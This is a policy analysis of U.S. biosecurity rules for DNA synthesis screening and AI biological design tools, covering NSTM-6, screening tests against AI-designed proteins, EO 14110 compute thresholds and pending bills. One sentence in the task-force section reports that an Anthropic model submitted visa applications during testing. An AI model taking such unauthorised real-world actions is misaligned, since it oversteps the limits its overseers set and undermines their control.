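The penalties closely match those in the July research policy. They include suits under the False Claims Act and up to five years without federal funding, and one researcher's violation can again count against the whole institution. A purchasing clerk's choice of supplier could now have serious consequences for a university, so many universities will probably block unlisted suppliers in their ordering systems.

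The requirements phase in over 340 days, ending on October 11, 2027. Until then, a federally funded laboratory can still buy from a supplier that has not been through the new process.

The policy gives suppliers detailed duties, but a company that does not want federally funded customers can ignore them all and be left off the list. The pressure on suppliers is therefore commercial, and its strength depends on how much of a company's business comes from federally funded laboratories.

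NSTM-6 places duties on buyers and suppliers of DNA, so a company that trains a genome model, sells access to it and never orders DNA has none. If the company takes a federal life sciences grant and orders DNA to test its model's designs, it has the same duties as a buyer that has never used AI. Supporters of screening see this as a merit of the policy, provided that screeners can recognize what the models design.

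### Whether screening catches AI-designed sequences

Screening software has traditionally compared an order with sequences of known threats and flagged close matches, which a newly designed sequence may not produce.

A team led by Microsoft researchers, with colleagues from screening organizations and DNA suppliers, published the best-known test of this problem in Science in October 2025. They used openly available design tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the sequences through four screening programs of the kind suppliers use.

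The programs were good at recognizing the natural proteins but could not reliably detect the altered versions. The researchers told the programs' makers and some government bodies about the weakness well before publication, and worked with the makers on a fix. After the update, the programs caught on average about 97 percent of the versions the researchers judged most likely to still work. The researchers also withheld some of the data from the published paper, and an international biosecurity organization now decides who may have it.

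The 97 percent figure is encouraging, but it covers only the versions that computer predictions rated most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the study could not show how many of the missed sequences would have been harmful. This matters because missing useless sequences does no harm, but a screening program fails if it misses even one working toxin.

The study also tested software, not suppliers. With a real order, a supplier may check whether the customer has a plausible reason to want it, and a person may review anything doubtful. Those checks could catch an order that the software passes. On the other hand, the test used altered versions of known proteins, so its results provide little evidence about a harmful protein that resembles nothing in nature or about the design of a whole virus.

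Scientists at NIST, working with some of the Microsoft team, tested whether such altered proteins work. They redesigned harmless proteins, as safe stand-ins for dangerous ones, and measured the activity of the new versions in the laboratory. In their 2025 preprint, they concluded that the design tools of the time were not yet powerful enough to reliably rewrite a given protein so that it both stayed active and escaped the screening software. This makes the Microsoft result less alarming, since many of the missed sequences would probably not have worked. But those tools are now more than a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since.

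More recent assessments of screening are less favorable. The Congressional Research Service, citing NIST, wrote in November 2026 that AI could design new sequences of concern that current screening tools cannot detect. CSIS doubted the official lists and also found that screening quality was uneven across the industry.

Even the people campaigning for screening have become more cautious. The day after their organization celebrated NSTM-6, Monrad and colleagues warned that AI agents may make many current protocols inadequate without further fixes, and that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough because genomes can be assembled from short pieces. They were optimistic that better algorithms and checks on shorter fragments could deal with both problems. But they conceded that screening might become less robust than they had hoped, and said they would give it lower priority if that happened.

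The evidence so far suggests that defenders can keep up with design tools, at least for designs based on known threats, but it does not suggest that any one fix will last. NSTM-6 is better suited to this than the 2024 framework was, because NIST can change its algorithm and retest the screeners when the design tools improve. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends building on NIST's "maturing" benchmarks, which measure what screening tools can do. If those benchmarks keep pace with the models, a verified screener should be harder to fool than the programs in the Microsoft study were at first.

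Some of the policy's safeguards also work when the software fails. A supplier can refuse a customer whose identity it cannot verify, whatever the sequence looks like. The records, kept for eight years, would give investigators a starting point after an unexplained outbreak, and the prospect of being traced might deter some people from ordering. Neither safeguard helps much against a well-run state program with respectable laboratories and its own synthesis machines, so screening is mainly a defense against individuals and small groups.

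### Buyers without federal money

The most common criticism of NSTM-6 is that it leaves out private buyers. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the policy as a start but pointed out that it covers only researchers with federal funding, as 王 reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in Science. Esvelt is particularly concerned about skilled people who act alone. They are unlikely to apply for federal grants, so the policy would probably not cover them.

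The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes the same criticism in more detail. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may buy from whomever they like. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but they are not required to, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. According to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards.

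Defenders of the funding approach can reasonably point to how much research the government funds. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) cited an estimate that the federal government funds 75 percent of life sciences research, and called the 2024 framework a significant step forward for that reason. Few suppliers will want to give up so many customers. A company that has already built a screening process may also find it simpler to screen every order than to work out which customers have grants, and Esvelt hopes companies will do this.

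The 75 percent figure probably overstates the protection, however, because it measures research, while the risk comes from a tiny number of people who can choose their supplier. If a policy covered 99 percent of orders, they would still have somewhere to buy. The same Johns Hopkins center noted that some companies, in the United States and especially abroad, save money by not screening, which gives them an advantage over those that do. NSTM-6 could increase this advantage among private customers, because it will add costs for certified suppliers but not for their unlisted competitors.

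The administration has acknowledged the gap but has not closed it. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the May 2025 order called for a strategy to achieve comprehensive screening where there is no federal funding. NSTM-6 says only that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls this an aspiration with no implementation details or means of enforcement.

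A rule for every supplier would need a statute, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) and two bills in Congress propose. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole domestic market. They have a commercial reason to do so, because a universal rule would impose the same costs on the competitors who now undercut them.

Foreign suppliers raise a similar problem. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that the policy has effect only in the United States, 王 reported. Hopkins is more hopeful, and argues that American requirements for market access could spread screening worldwide through economic incentives, without a treaty. A foreign company that wants to sell to American universities will have to meet NIST's standards, and it may then use the same system at home. As with private buyers in the United States, this incentive does not affect a supplier that does not want the business.

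The targets Monrad and colleagues have set for 2030 show how far supporters think screening has to go. They want more than 80 percent of the companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, while DNA remains cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers. The first target may be further off than it appears from the consortium's share of the industry, which is thought to be 80 percent already. If that figure refers to the volume of DNA sold, the share of companies could be much lower, because the firms that do not screen are probably small.

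### Older machines, short orders and NIST's budget

Gronvall also worries about benchtop synthesizers that laboratories already own. NSTM-6's requirements apply to newly supplied machines, so those now in use can keep printing DNA without screening. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. A laboratory with a working synthesizer has little reason to accept such an offer unless it is generous.

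The gap should shrink as existing machines wear out, though how quickly will depend on the manufacturers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts the rules for new machines among the policy's strengths. Monrad and colleagues consider securing benchtop synthesizers necessary for their goals and say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works on the problem full-time.

Esvelt also criticized some of the policy's wording as vague, and thinks a determined person could still get around the 50-nucleotide minimum. A lower minimum would mean many more checks on the very short pieces of DNA that laboratories constantly order for routine tests. The supporters at Sentinel Bio seem to share the concern, since they are already working on methods for shorter fragments. The 50-nucleotide minimum is best understood as a compromise that could be revisited in NIST's standards and in the policy's reviews, which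 take place at least every four years.

Funding may be the most immediate difficulty. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he also told Science that NIST has to do a great deal in a short time and is not certain to get the funds. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

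The rest of the system depends on NIST, which must write the standards and then verify a screener before suppliers can send their orders to one. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to postpone the October 2027 date or leave funded laboratories with few places to buy DNA. The administration was 15 months late with the policy itself, so another delay would not be surprising.

NIST already runs a program on the biosecurity of synthetic DNA, according to the Congressional Research Service. Through it, NIST works with industry to improve screening standards and looks for ways to reduce the risks of AI design tools. NIST can also build on the existing industry protocol, though the consortium behind that protocol has not yet decided how to incorporate NSTM-6.

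Esvelt also expects a lot of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions. The public list should spare them assessing suppliers one by one, a task the 2024 framework largely left to the buyer. They will still have to find out who at a large university buys DNA, from whom and through which accounts, and get all of those buyers to change their habits within a year.

Gronvall's broader objection is that screening covers only one route to a dangerous organism, because scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. Gronvall considers screening necessary but would put more resources into vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Monrad and colleagues have partly conceded that screening misses other routes. Sentinel Bio is starting a second program on contract research companies, automated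 laboratories and the supply of live pathogens, all of which could help someone build an agent without placing an unusual order for DNA.

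## The case for federal reporting and testing duties on developers

Neither grant terms nor DNA screening covers a start-up that trains a genome model with investors' money and never buys DNA. A duty on developers would cover it, because the duty would apply before release to whoever trains the model, regardless of who paid for the training.

The timing matters most when a developer plans to publish the weights, because the government can ask for a delay or prepare for the consequences only before they are public. An early warning would be useful even if no official could stop the release. NIST could run the new model's designs through the screening programs it verifies and have the programs' makers fix whatever they miss, much as the Microsoft team did on its own initiative in 2025. With a reporting duty, the warning would no longer depend on the researchers' goodwill.

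Supporters also argue that the government can test some things better than a company can. Microsoft's December policy paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), gives this as a reason for direct public scrutiny of the most advanced models, whose risks are new and for which government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable. In biology, sensitive data could include what officials know about past weapons programs, which they would be very unlikely to share with a start-up designing its own tests.

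A reporting duty requires a developer to disclose what it is training and the results of any tests it has run, while a testing duty requires it to run the tests or give the model to someone who will. The federal government imposed a reporting duty from January 2024 to January 2025 but has never imposed a general testing duty.

### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models". The companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

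- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those
- how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior, and what the company had done in response.

NIST was supposed to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, a company had to report the results of any test it had run on whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. But the order did not require companies to run such tests, so a company that had run none had no results to report.

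The order did try to improve the government's own testing. Section 4.1 directed the Energy Department to build tools to evaluate whether a model's outputs might represent biological or other threats. It also directed NIST to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, focusing on cybersecurity and biosecurity.

The order also set thresholds that would apply until Commerce defined its own. They covered any model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model trained primarily on biological sequence data using more than 10²³, a thousandth as much. The order also required reports on computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At its theoretical top speed, a cluster of that size would take more than 11 days to reach the general threshold and about 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

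The lower threshold was hard to reconcile with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which required broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and usefulness across a wide range of contexts. A company could have argued that a model trained only on DNA met at most the parameter requirement. Commerce would probably have won that argument, because the interim rule applied to "any model" above the thresholds, and the biological threshold would have had almost no purpose if the definition excluded models trained on biological data.

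### Which biological models crossed the threshold

There is a standard way to estimate training compute from two numbers that developers often publish:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is one unit of training data, such as a letter of DNA in a genome model or an amino acid in a protein model. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It does about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six.

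Brixi and colleagues' 2025 paper on Evo 2 reports 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens for the large version:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The protein model ESM3 comes from EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers. Hayes and colleagues' paper on it reports 98 billion parameters for the largest version and 771 billion unique tokens:

6 × (98 × 10⁹) × (771 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.5 × 10²³ operations

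This is an underestimate, because the model saw many of those tokens more than once. The paper's own total is 1.07 × 10²⁴.

| Model | Operations | Against 10²³ (biological) | Against 10²⁶ (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22 times over | 45 times under |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 11 times over | 93 times under |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 × 10²³ | about level | about 1,000 times under |
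| RoseTTAFold | 3.7 × 10²⁰ at most | 270 times under | 270,000 times under |

The two large models were well above the biological threshold but far below the general one, so the order would not have covered either without the lower threshold.

The small version of Evo 2 was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.008 × 10²³ operations if it had exactly 7 billion parameters. With 6.9 billion, the total would have been under the 10²³ threshold. The formula is too rough to settle a case this close, and a developer in that position could have stayed under the threshold by stopping training slightly sooner.

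EvolutionaryScale, a company, would have had to report ESM3, which it announced in June 2024, while the order was in force. Whether the duty covered Evo 2 is less clear. The developers announced the model in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked, but the duty covered ongoing and planned training, and most of the work probably took place before the revocation. The order also applied to "companies", which it did not define, and the Arc Institute is a nonprofit. Nvidia, its partner on Evo 2, is a company, so Commerce could at least have asked Nvidia.

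The biological threshold of 10²³ operations was low, but most academic tools would still have fallen below it. At RoseTTAFold's cost per operation, reaching it would have cost about $2.7 million in 2023, and newer chips have since reduced that cost. A well-funded start-up can afford that, but few university laboratories can. It is hard to determine whether models below the threshold are less dangerous.

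### The 2024 proposal and the 2025 revocation

On January 26, 2024, without first issuing a regulation, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing the relevant models. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

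Each quarter, a developer would email the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer them. If an answer was incomplete, the developer would have 14 days to correct it. A developer with nothing new to report would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

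The proposal left the biological threshold out of this system. It mentioned the 10²³ figure and said that a "separate survey" would cover models trained mainly on biological sequences, but gave no date or questions for that survey. Under the draft, EvolutionaryScale and the Arc Institute would not have had to send a quarterly notice about ESM3 or Evo 2.

The proposal also suited biology better than the order did because it defined "company" to include any organized group of people, and gave academic institutions and research centers as examples. If Commerce had used that definition in the biological survey, nonprofit status would not have exempted the Arc Institute.

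The reporting burden looks light. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced, and that the survey would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. A nonprofit or university laboratory might have found it harder to spare the staff, but a biological survey could also have been shorter.

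The law firm Hinckley Allen warned clients that failing to comply with the proposed rule could bring civil and criminal penalties, and it expected a final rule within months. But the proposal only required developers to answer questions. It did not allow Commerce to delay a release, even if the answers were alarming.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, both thresholds, and the plan for a biological survey. It did not change the Defense Production Act, the statute under which Commerce had demanded the information, so a later president could try to require the reports again.

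How well the duty worked in its one year is hard to judge. Because Commerce promised to keep the answers confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether any report changed what a developer or an official did. Supporters of reporting can say that the system ran without obvious harm to the industry, but they cannot name a danger that it caught.

### What developers are asked to do now

Since the revocation, the federal government has relied on cooperation.

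| Arrangement | Is biology covered? | What must a developer do? | What if it does not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Yes, in tests published in 2024 | Nothing, unless it chooses to sign | No legal penalty |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | No, the threshold depends on cyber capability | Nothing; it may offer early access | No penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes, as one of the risks to monitor | The six signatories have promised internal controls and audits | No legal penalty |
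| Terminology order, September 2026 | No | Nothing | Not applicable |

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that included biological tasks.

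Those tests showed that developers will let the government examine a model's biological abilities without a law requiring it. But both models were general-purpose and are now two years old. A developer of biological design tools could volunteer for the same testing, though it would have less reason to than OpenAI or Anthropic, which want to sell to the government and face far more public attention.

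The center's independence is now in doubt too. It appears to have been renamed CAISSI. According to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), a November Associated Press story on PBS News, the White House recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, although the center belongs to the Commerce Department. This would also be a problem for a compulsory system, because the public and the companies required to submit their models need to trust that politics will not affect the test results.

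### Executive Order 14409

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the June 2026 order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The law firm Morrison Foerster attributes the change to concerns that the earlier version could make American AI less competitive (*Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*).

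The version he signed, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

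A genome model cannot hack, so it would not qualify, even if its designs were extremely dangerous. A general-purpose model that is good at both hacking and biology could qualify because of its hacking ability. The government would then have access to the model and could presumably ask to test its biology capabilities too, but the order does not require this.

Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met officials at the White House on August 4, 2026 and agreed to the resulting framework. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework's details, which only participating companies would know.

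### The September accord

The accord of September 29, 2026 does mention biology. It calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it independently, and a committee of independent directors should oversee all of this and make sure problems get fixed.

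No layer of the accord involves telling the government what the tests found. The auditor works for the company and sends its reports to the company's board. Companies could therefore do a great deal of biological testing under the accord without any government official learning of a dangerous model before its release.

The accord itself set no dates, but the companies agreed to some on December 3 after meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a first meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. The parties also have not fully defined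 the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by Semafor. The accord's mention of biosecurity suggests that it will be one of them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He told reporters that the signatories' companies were at stake if something went wrong, Scribner and colleagues reported. That is a real incentive for a company preparing to sell shares or win government contracts, but a much weaker one for a small, little-known developer of biological tools, and no such developer signed.

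Trump also signed an executive order that day, which is easy to confuse with the accord. The order has no safety requirements. It directs federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The task force has come closer to demanding reports. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and told AI laboratories to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). An Anthropic model had prompted this by submitting visa applications during testing, according to the State Department (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Incident reports describe what a model has already done, but a biological design tool might never cause such an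 incident, because the danger comes from what a person later builds with its output.

### Why the administration prefers cooperation

The June order's opening section credits American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". On this view, a duty to report or test would slow American developers but not their foreign competitors. The argument has some force in biology, because many developers are abroad and an American rule would not reach them.

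Cooperation has also been quicker. Commerce did not finish its rule in the almost 15 months between Biden's order and the order's revocation, while the accord's deadlines came about nine weeks after it was signed. Promises are also easier to revise. If the signatories discover that a biological test is useless, they can replace it without a new rulemaking, and the accord has them meet regularly to agree on standards.

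A company that trusts the government may also tell it more. A company facing a legal demand will have its lawyers write the answer, and may disclose only what the question requires. A company that volunteers can let government scientists work with its staff, and may get classified advice in return.

The accord's supporters could add that, in one respect, it covers more than the duty Trump revoked. Section 4.2 required companies to hand over test results but did not require them to test. The accord's signatories have promised to monitor biological risks and to have an outsider check the work. According to Basu, Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

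### What critics want instead

Critics answer that a company can drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. If an auditor finds a serious biological danger a week before a major launch, the company will be under pressure to release the model anyway, and people outside it may never learn of the warning. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

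The June framework has also drawn complaints about secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported that the government would not publish the framework's thresholds or the models it covers, and that smaller AI laboratories were unhappy. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that a classified threshold lets the government expand or narrow its review without public notice. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of dangerous abilities would help people who want to do harm. But Commerce's 2024 proposal showed that a government can publish who must report and when, while keeping developers' answers confidential.

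Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that Senate Democrats have criticized the administration for a lack of clarity about how it governs AI. This makes competitiveness an argument for federal duties, since a company can plan for a published rule more easily than for a president's changing preferences.

Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, has gone further than most of the industry. In its December paper, it says the law should require government testing before release at the "true frontier", in addition to companies' own evaluations and independent assessments, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. The burden of this rule would fall first on whichever companies have the strongest models, so Microsoft may not bear most of it. Still, a large developer's request for compulsory testing is decent evidence that the industry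 could tolerate it.

For biological design tools, a law that defines the frontier by general ability or by a single compute threshold would leave the same gap as Commerce's proposed rule. The bills now in Congress that would mandate testing need to address this problem too.

A reporting duty with a low threshold would be a light enough burden to try again. It would have covered the two largest tools in the worked example, and the government would have known about them before anyone could download them. But the government would not have learned from the reports whether the tools were dangerous, because the developer might not have tested for that. A testing duty could provide that information, but it would burden developers more, and officials would first have to decide which biological tests to require and what results should delay a model's release.

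## The case for an act of Congress

The reporting duty President Biden imposed ended in January 2025 because the next president revoked the order that created it. The DNA screening policy of November 2026 (NSTM-6) could end the same way, and it does not bind private buyers. Supporters of legislation want Congress to solve both problems. A statute can bind every developer and supplier in the American market, whoever pays for their work, and no president can repeal one alone.

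The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes this argument about DNA. It says the White House has created a workable system for federally funded science, but points out that a future administration can revise it. It wants Congress to pass a law early in 2027 that covers everyone.

The administration has conceded part of the case for legislation. In a letter dated June 24, 2026, Democratic senator Ossoff (2026) asked the director of OSTP what further statutory authority the office needed. Less than four weeks later, the administration acknowledged in a footnote to its July research policy that only a statute could stop all dangerous gain-of-function research.

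A statute would constrain later administrations more than an executive order does, though it is less permanent than its supporters sometimes imply. The main bills leave the details to regulations, which a later administration can rewrite, and the Justice Department can decline to bring cases. But rewriting a regulation normally takes a public process that opponents can challenge in court, and a court can order an agency to act when it misses a deadline Congress set. The White House missed its own deadline for NSTM-6 by 15 months, and nobody could sue over the delay because executive orders normally create no rights that outsiders can enforce.

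### The open letter of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, a large group of scientists, executives and former officials urged Congress in a letter to make DNA screening mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organize the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it. So did David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and directs the Institute for Protein Design, and the chief executives of the DNA companies Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies.

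The letter's signatories disagree about much else. They include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*. Both could sign because support for screening, the signatories write, "does not depend on any particular view of AI". They call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". Scientists have known for more than two decades how to rebuild viruses from strands of DNA, so the case for screening DNA orders predates current AI models.

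They ask for checks on sequences and customers before anything ships, and for records of what suppliers sold. Investigators could use the records to trace a threat that got past the checks, including one assembled from orders that looked harmless individually.

The letter proposes no requirements for model developers. The AI executives who signed it endorsed a rule for another industry, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would accept for their own. The DNA companies' signatures are better evidence that the rule is workable, since those companies would have to follow it.

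### What S. 3741 would require

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed screening bill on January 29, 2026. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to write binding regulations for "covered providers", meaning companies or people who make synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that synthesize it, and sell them to customers in the United States.

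A covered provider would have to screen orders against a federal list of sequences of concern and verify that its customers are who they say they are and have a legitimate purpose. It would also need a way to share information about suspicious orders, without exposing customers' private data, so that someone could notice when a customer splits a dangerous sequence between several companies. Commerce would set up audits and mock attacks at random intervals. Anyone who receives federal money for any purpose, not just life sciences, could buy only from a compliant provider.

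The Attorney General could sue a provider that breaks the screening rules. A court could order the provider to stop and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company, both adjusted for inflation. A small provider that saves money by not screening probably could not afford that, though a large one could.

The case for a universal rule rests partly on tests of the current market. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025*, a summary of the bill by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites red-team studies in which several American companies were willing to ship fragments of Select Agent viruses without asking about the customer. It also quotes Emily Leproust, the head of Twist Bioscience, as saying that the vast majority of DNA companies are good actors but some are not.

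The bill has some gaps of its own:

- A company that resells DNA made by someone else does not appear to be a covered provider, although a company that resells machines is.
- An American supplier that sells only to foreign customers falls outside the definition.
- The bill sets no period for keeping records, which the open letter's signatories asked for and NSTM-6 requires.
- The damages apply to suppliers that fail to screen. The bill lists no penalty for a federally funded buyer who uses the wrong supplier.

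The bill also has a drafting error in its enforcement clause, which refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist. A committee could easily fix all of these problems, but so far the bill has gone no further than the Senate Commerce Committee.

S. 3741 treats biological AI as a tool for the government. NIST would research prototype "sequence-to-function" models, which predict what a stretch of DNA does, to help keep the list of dangerous sequences up to date. The developer of a design tool would have no duties under the bill unless it also sold DNA.

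Rules for developers could still follow from the bill indirectly. It gives OSTP 90 days to review all federal biosecurity oversight and write a plan for improving it, and OSTP must then tell Congress what new powers the government needs. In a statement from his office, Senator Cotton called the bill an "important first step" toward a comprehensive framework. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) also welcomed it, in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, because the country still lacks clear, accountable oversight of biological risks. They trace the idea partly to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created to advise it.

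### The House bills on DNA

H.R. 10197, introduced on August 31, 2026, is the House counterpart. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) gives the bill's purpose as improving the security of DNA and RNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". The mention of foreign commerce suggests that the sponsors may want to cover exports, which S. 3741 leaves out.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them. The combined bill would cover every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, including those that sell abroad. Commerce would write the rules within a year and review them every two years, as in S. 3741. NIST would test and verify the screeners, including against AI-designed sequences. S. 3741 would already have NIST evaluate screening methods, but it does not mention AI-designed sequences.

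Another House bill has advanced further because it would require much less. H.R. 3029, from Representatives Andrea Salinas, a Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Republican, directs NIST to research screening and bring industry, universities and nonprofits together to work on standards, but it does not require anyone to screen. The House Science Committee's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, a one-page summary, calls this a "proactive and balanced approach". Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, told the House that the bill would protect American leadership in the life sciences and the public's security, according to the Congressional Record. The House passed it, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on July 21, 2026, BillTrack50 reports.

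The House's *H.R. 3029* (2026) would authorize $5 million a year for this work from 2027 to 2031. S. 3741 authorizes no money, though it would give NIST and Commerce far more to do. Congress could sensibly pass both, since H.R. 3029 would help pay for standards that S. 3741 would make compulsory.

### Which bills would cover a design tool

If the Arc Institute trained a successor to Evo 2 and planned to publish the weights, none of the DNA bills would affect the release. The bills on AI models might, depending on how they define the models they cover.

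A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department run mandatory evaluations of advanced AI systems. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Hawley supported Trump's voluntary order on frontier models but wanted to "go farther" and make reporting and monitoring compulsory. The Energy Department would be a reasonable place to test for biological dangers because its national laboratories have long experience with classified weapons work.

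The difficulty is how to define "advanced." If it means trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold in Biden's order, the new genome model would qualify only if it used about 45 times the training compute of Evo 2. A separate threshold for biological models would solve this problem, and Biden's order provides a template for one.

The Congressional Research Service describes two more Senate bills. S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and is also meant to guard against unintended uses of AI to develop chemical, biological and other threats. S. 4363 would have the next federal biodefense threat assessment examine engineered organisms and how to modernize the related laws and programs. Neither description mentions a testing requirement for developers. But S. 3952 could produce the tests that a later mandate would need, and the assessment under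 S. 4363 could provide evidence of whether a mandate is necessary.

| Bill | Subject | Duty on a design tool's developer? | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | Mandatory DNA screening | No | Senate Commerce Committee, January 2026 |
| H.R. 10197 | Security of DNA synthesis | None in its stated purpose | House Energy and Commerce Committee, after its introduction in August 2026 |
| H.R. 3029 | NIST research on screening standards | No | Passed the House; Senate Commerce Committee, July 2026 |
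| S. 3952 | AI standards and evaluation tools | None described | Introduced |
| S. 4363 | Biodefense threat assessment | None described | Introduced |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Mandatory federal evaluation of advanced AI | Only if the tool counts as "advanced" | Sponsors still seeking a vote in September 2026 |
| Warner | AI Safety Board with access before release | Only if the tool counts as "frontier" AI | Blocked in the Senate, September 29, 2026 |

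So the bills most likely to pass are about DNA, and the ones that would impose duties on developers were written mainly for chatbots. The list suggests that Congress was not thinking about developers of biological design tools.

### Proposals from Anthropic and Harvard

Anthropic has proposed broader duties for companies like itself. Its June 2026 policy framework, as the Congressional Research Service summarizes it, covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development. Developers of frontier models would have to test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish their findings, and answer to a government agency. The framework also addresses how society can prepare for biological and cyber threats that these measures fail to prevent.

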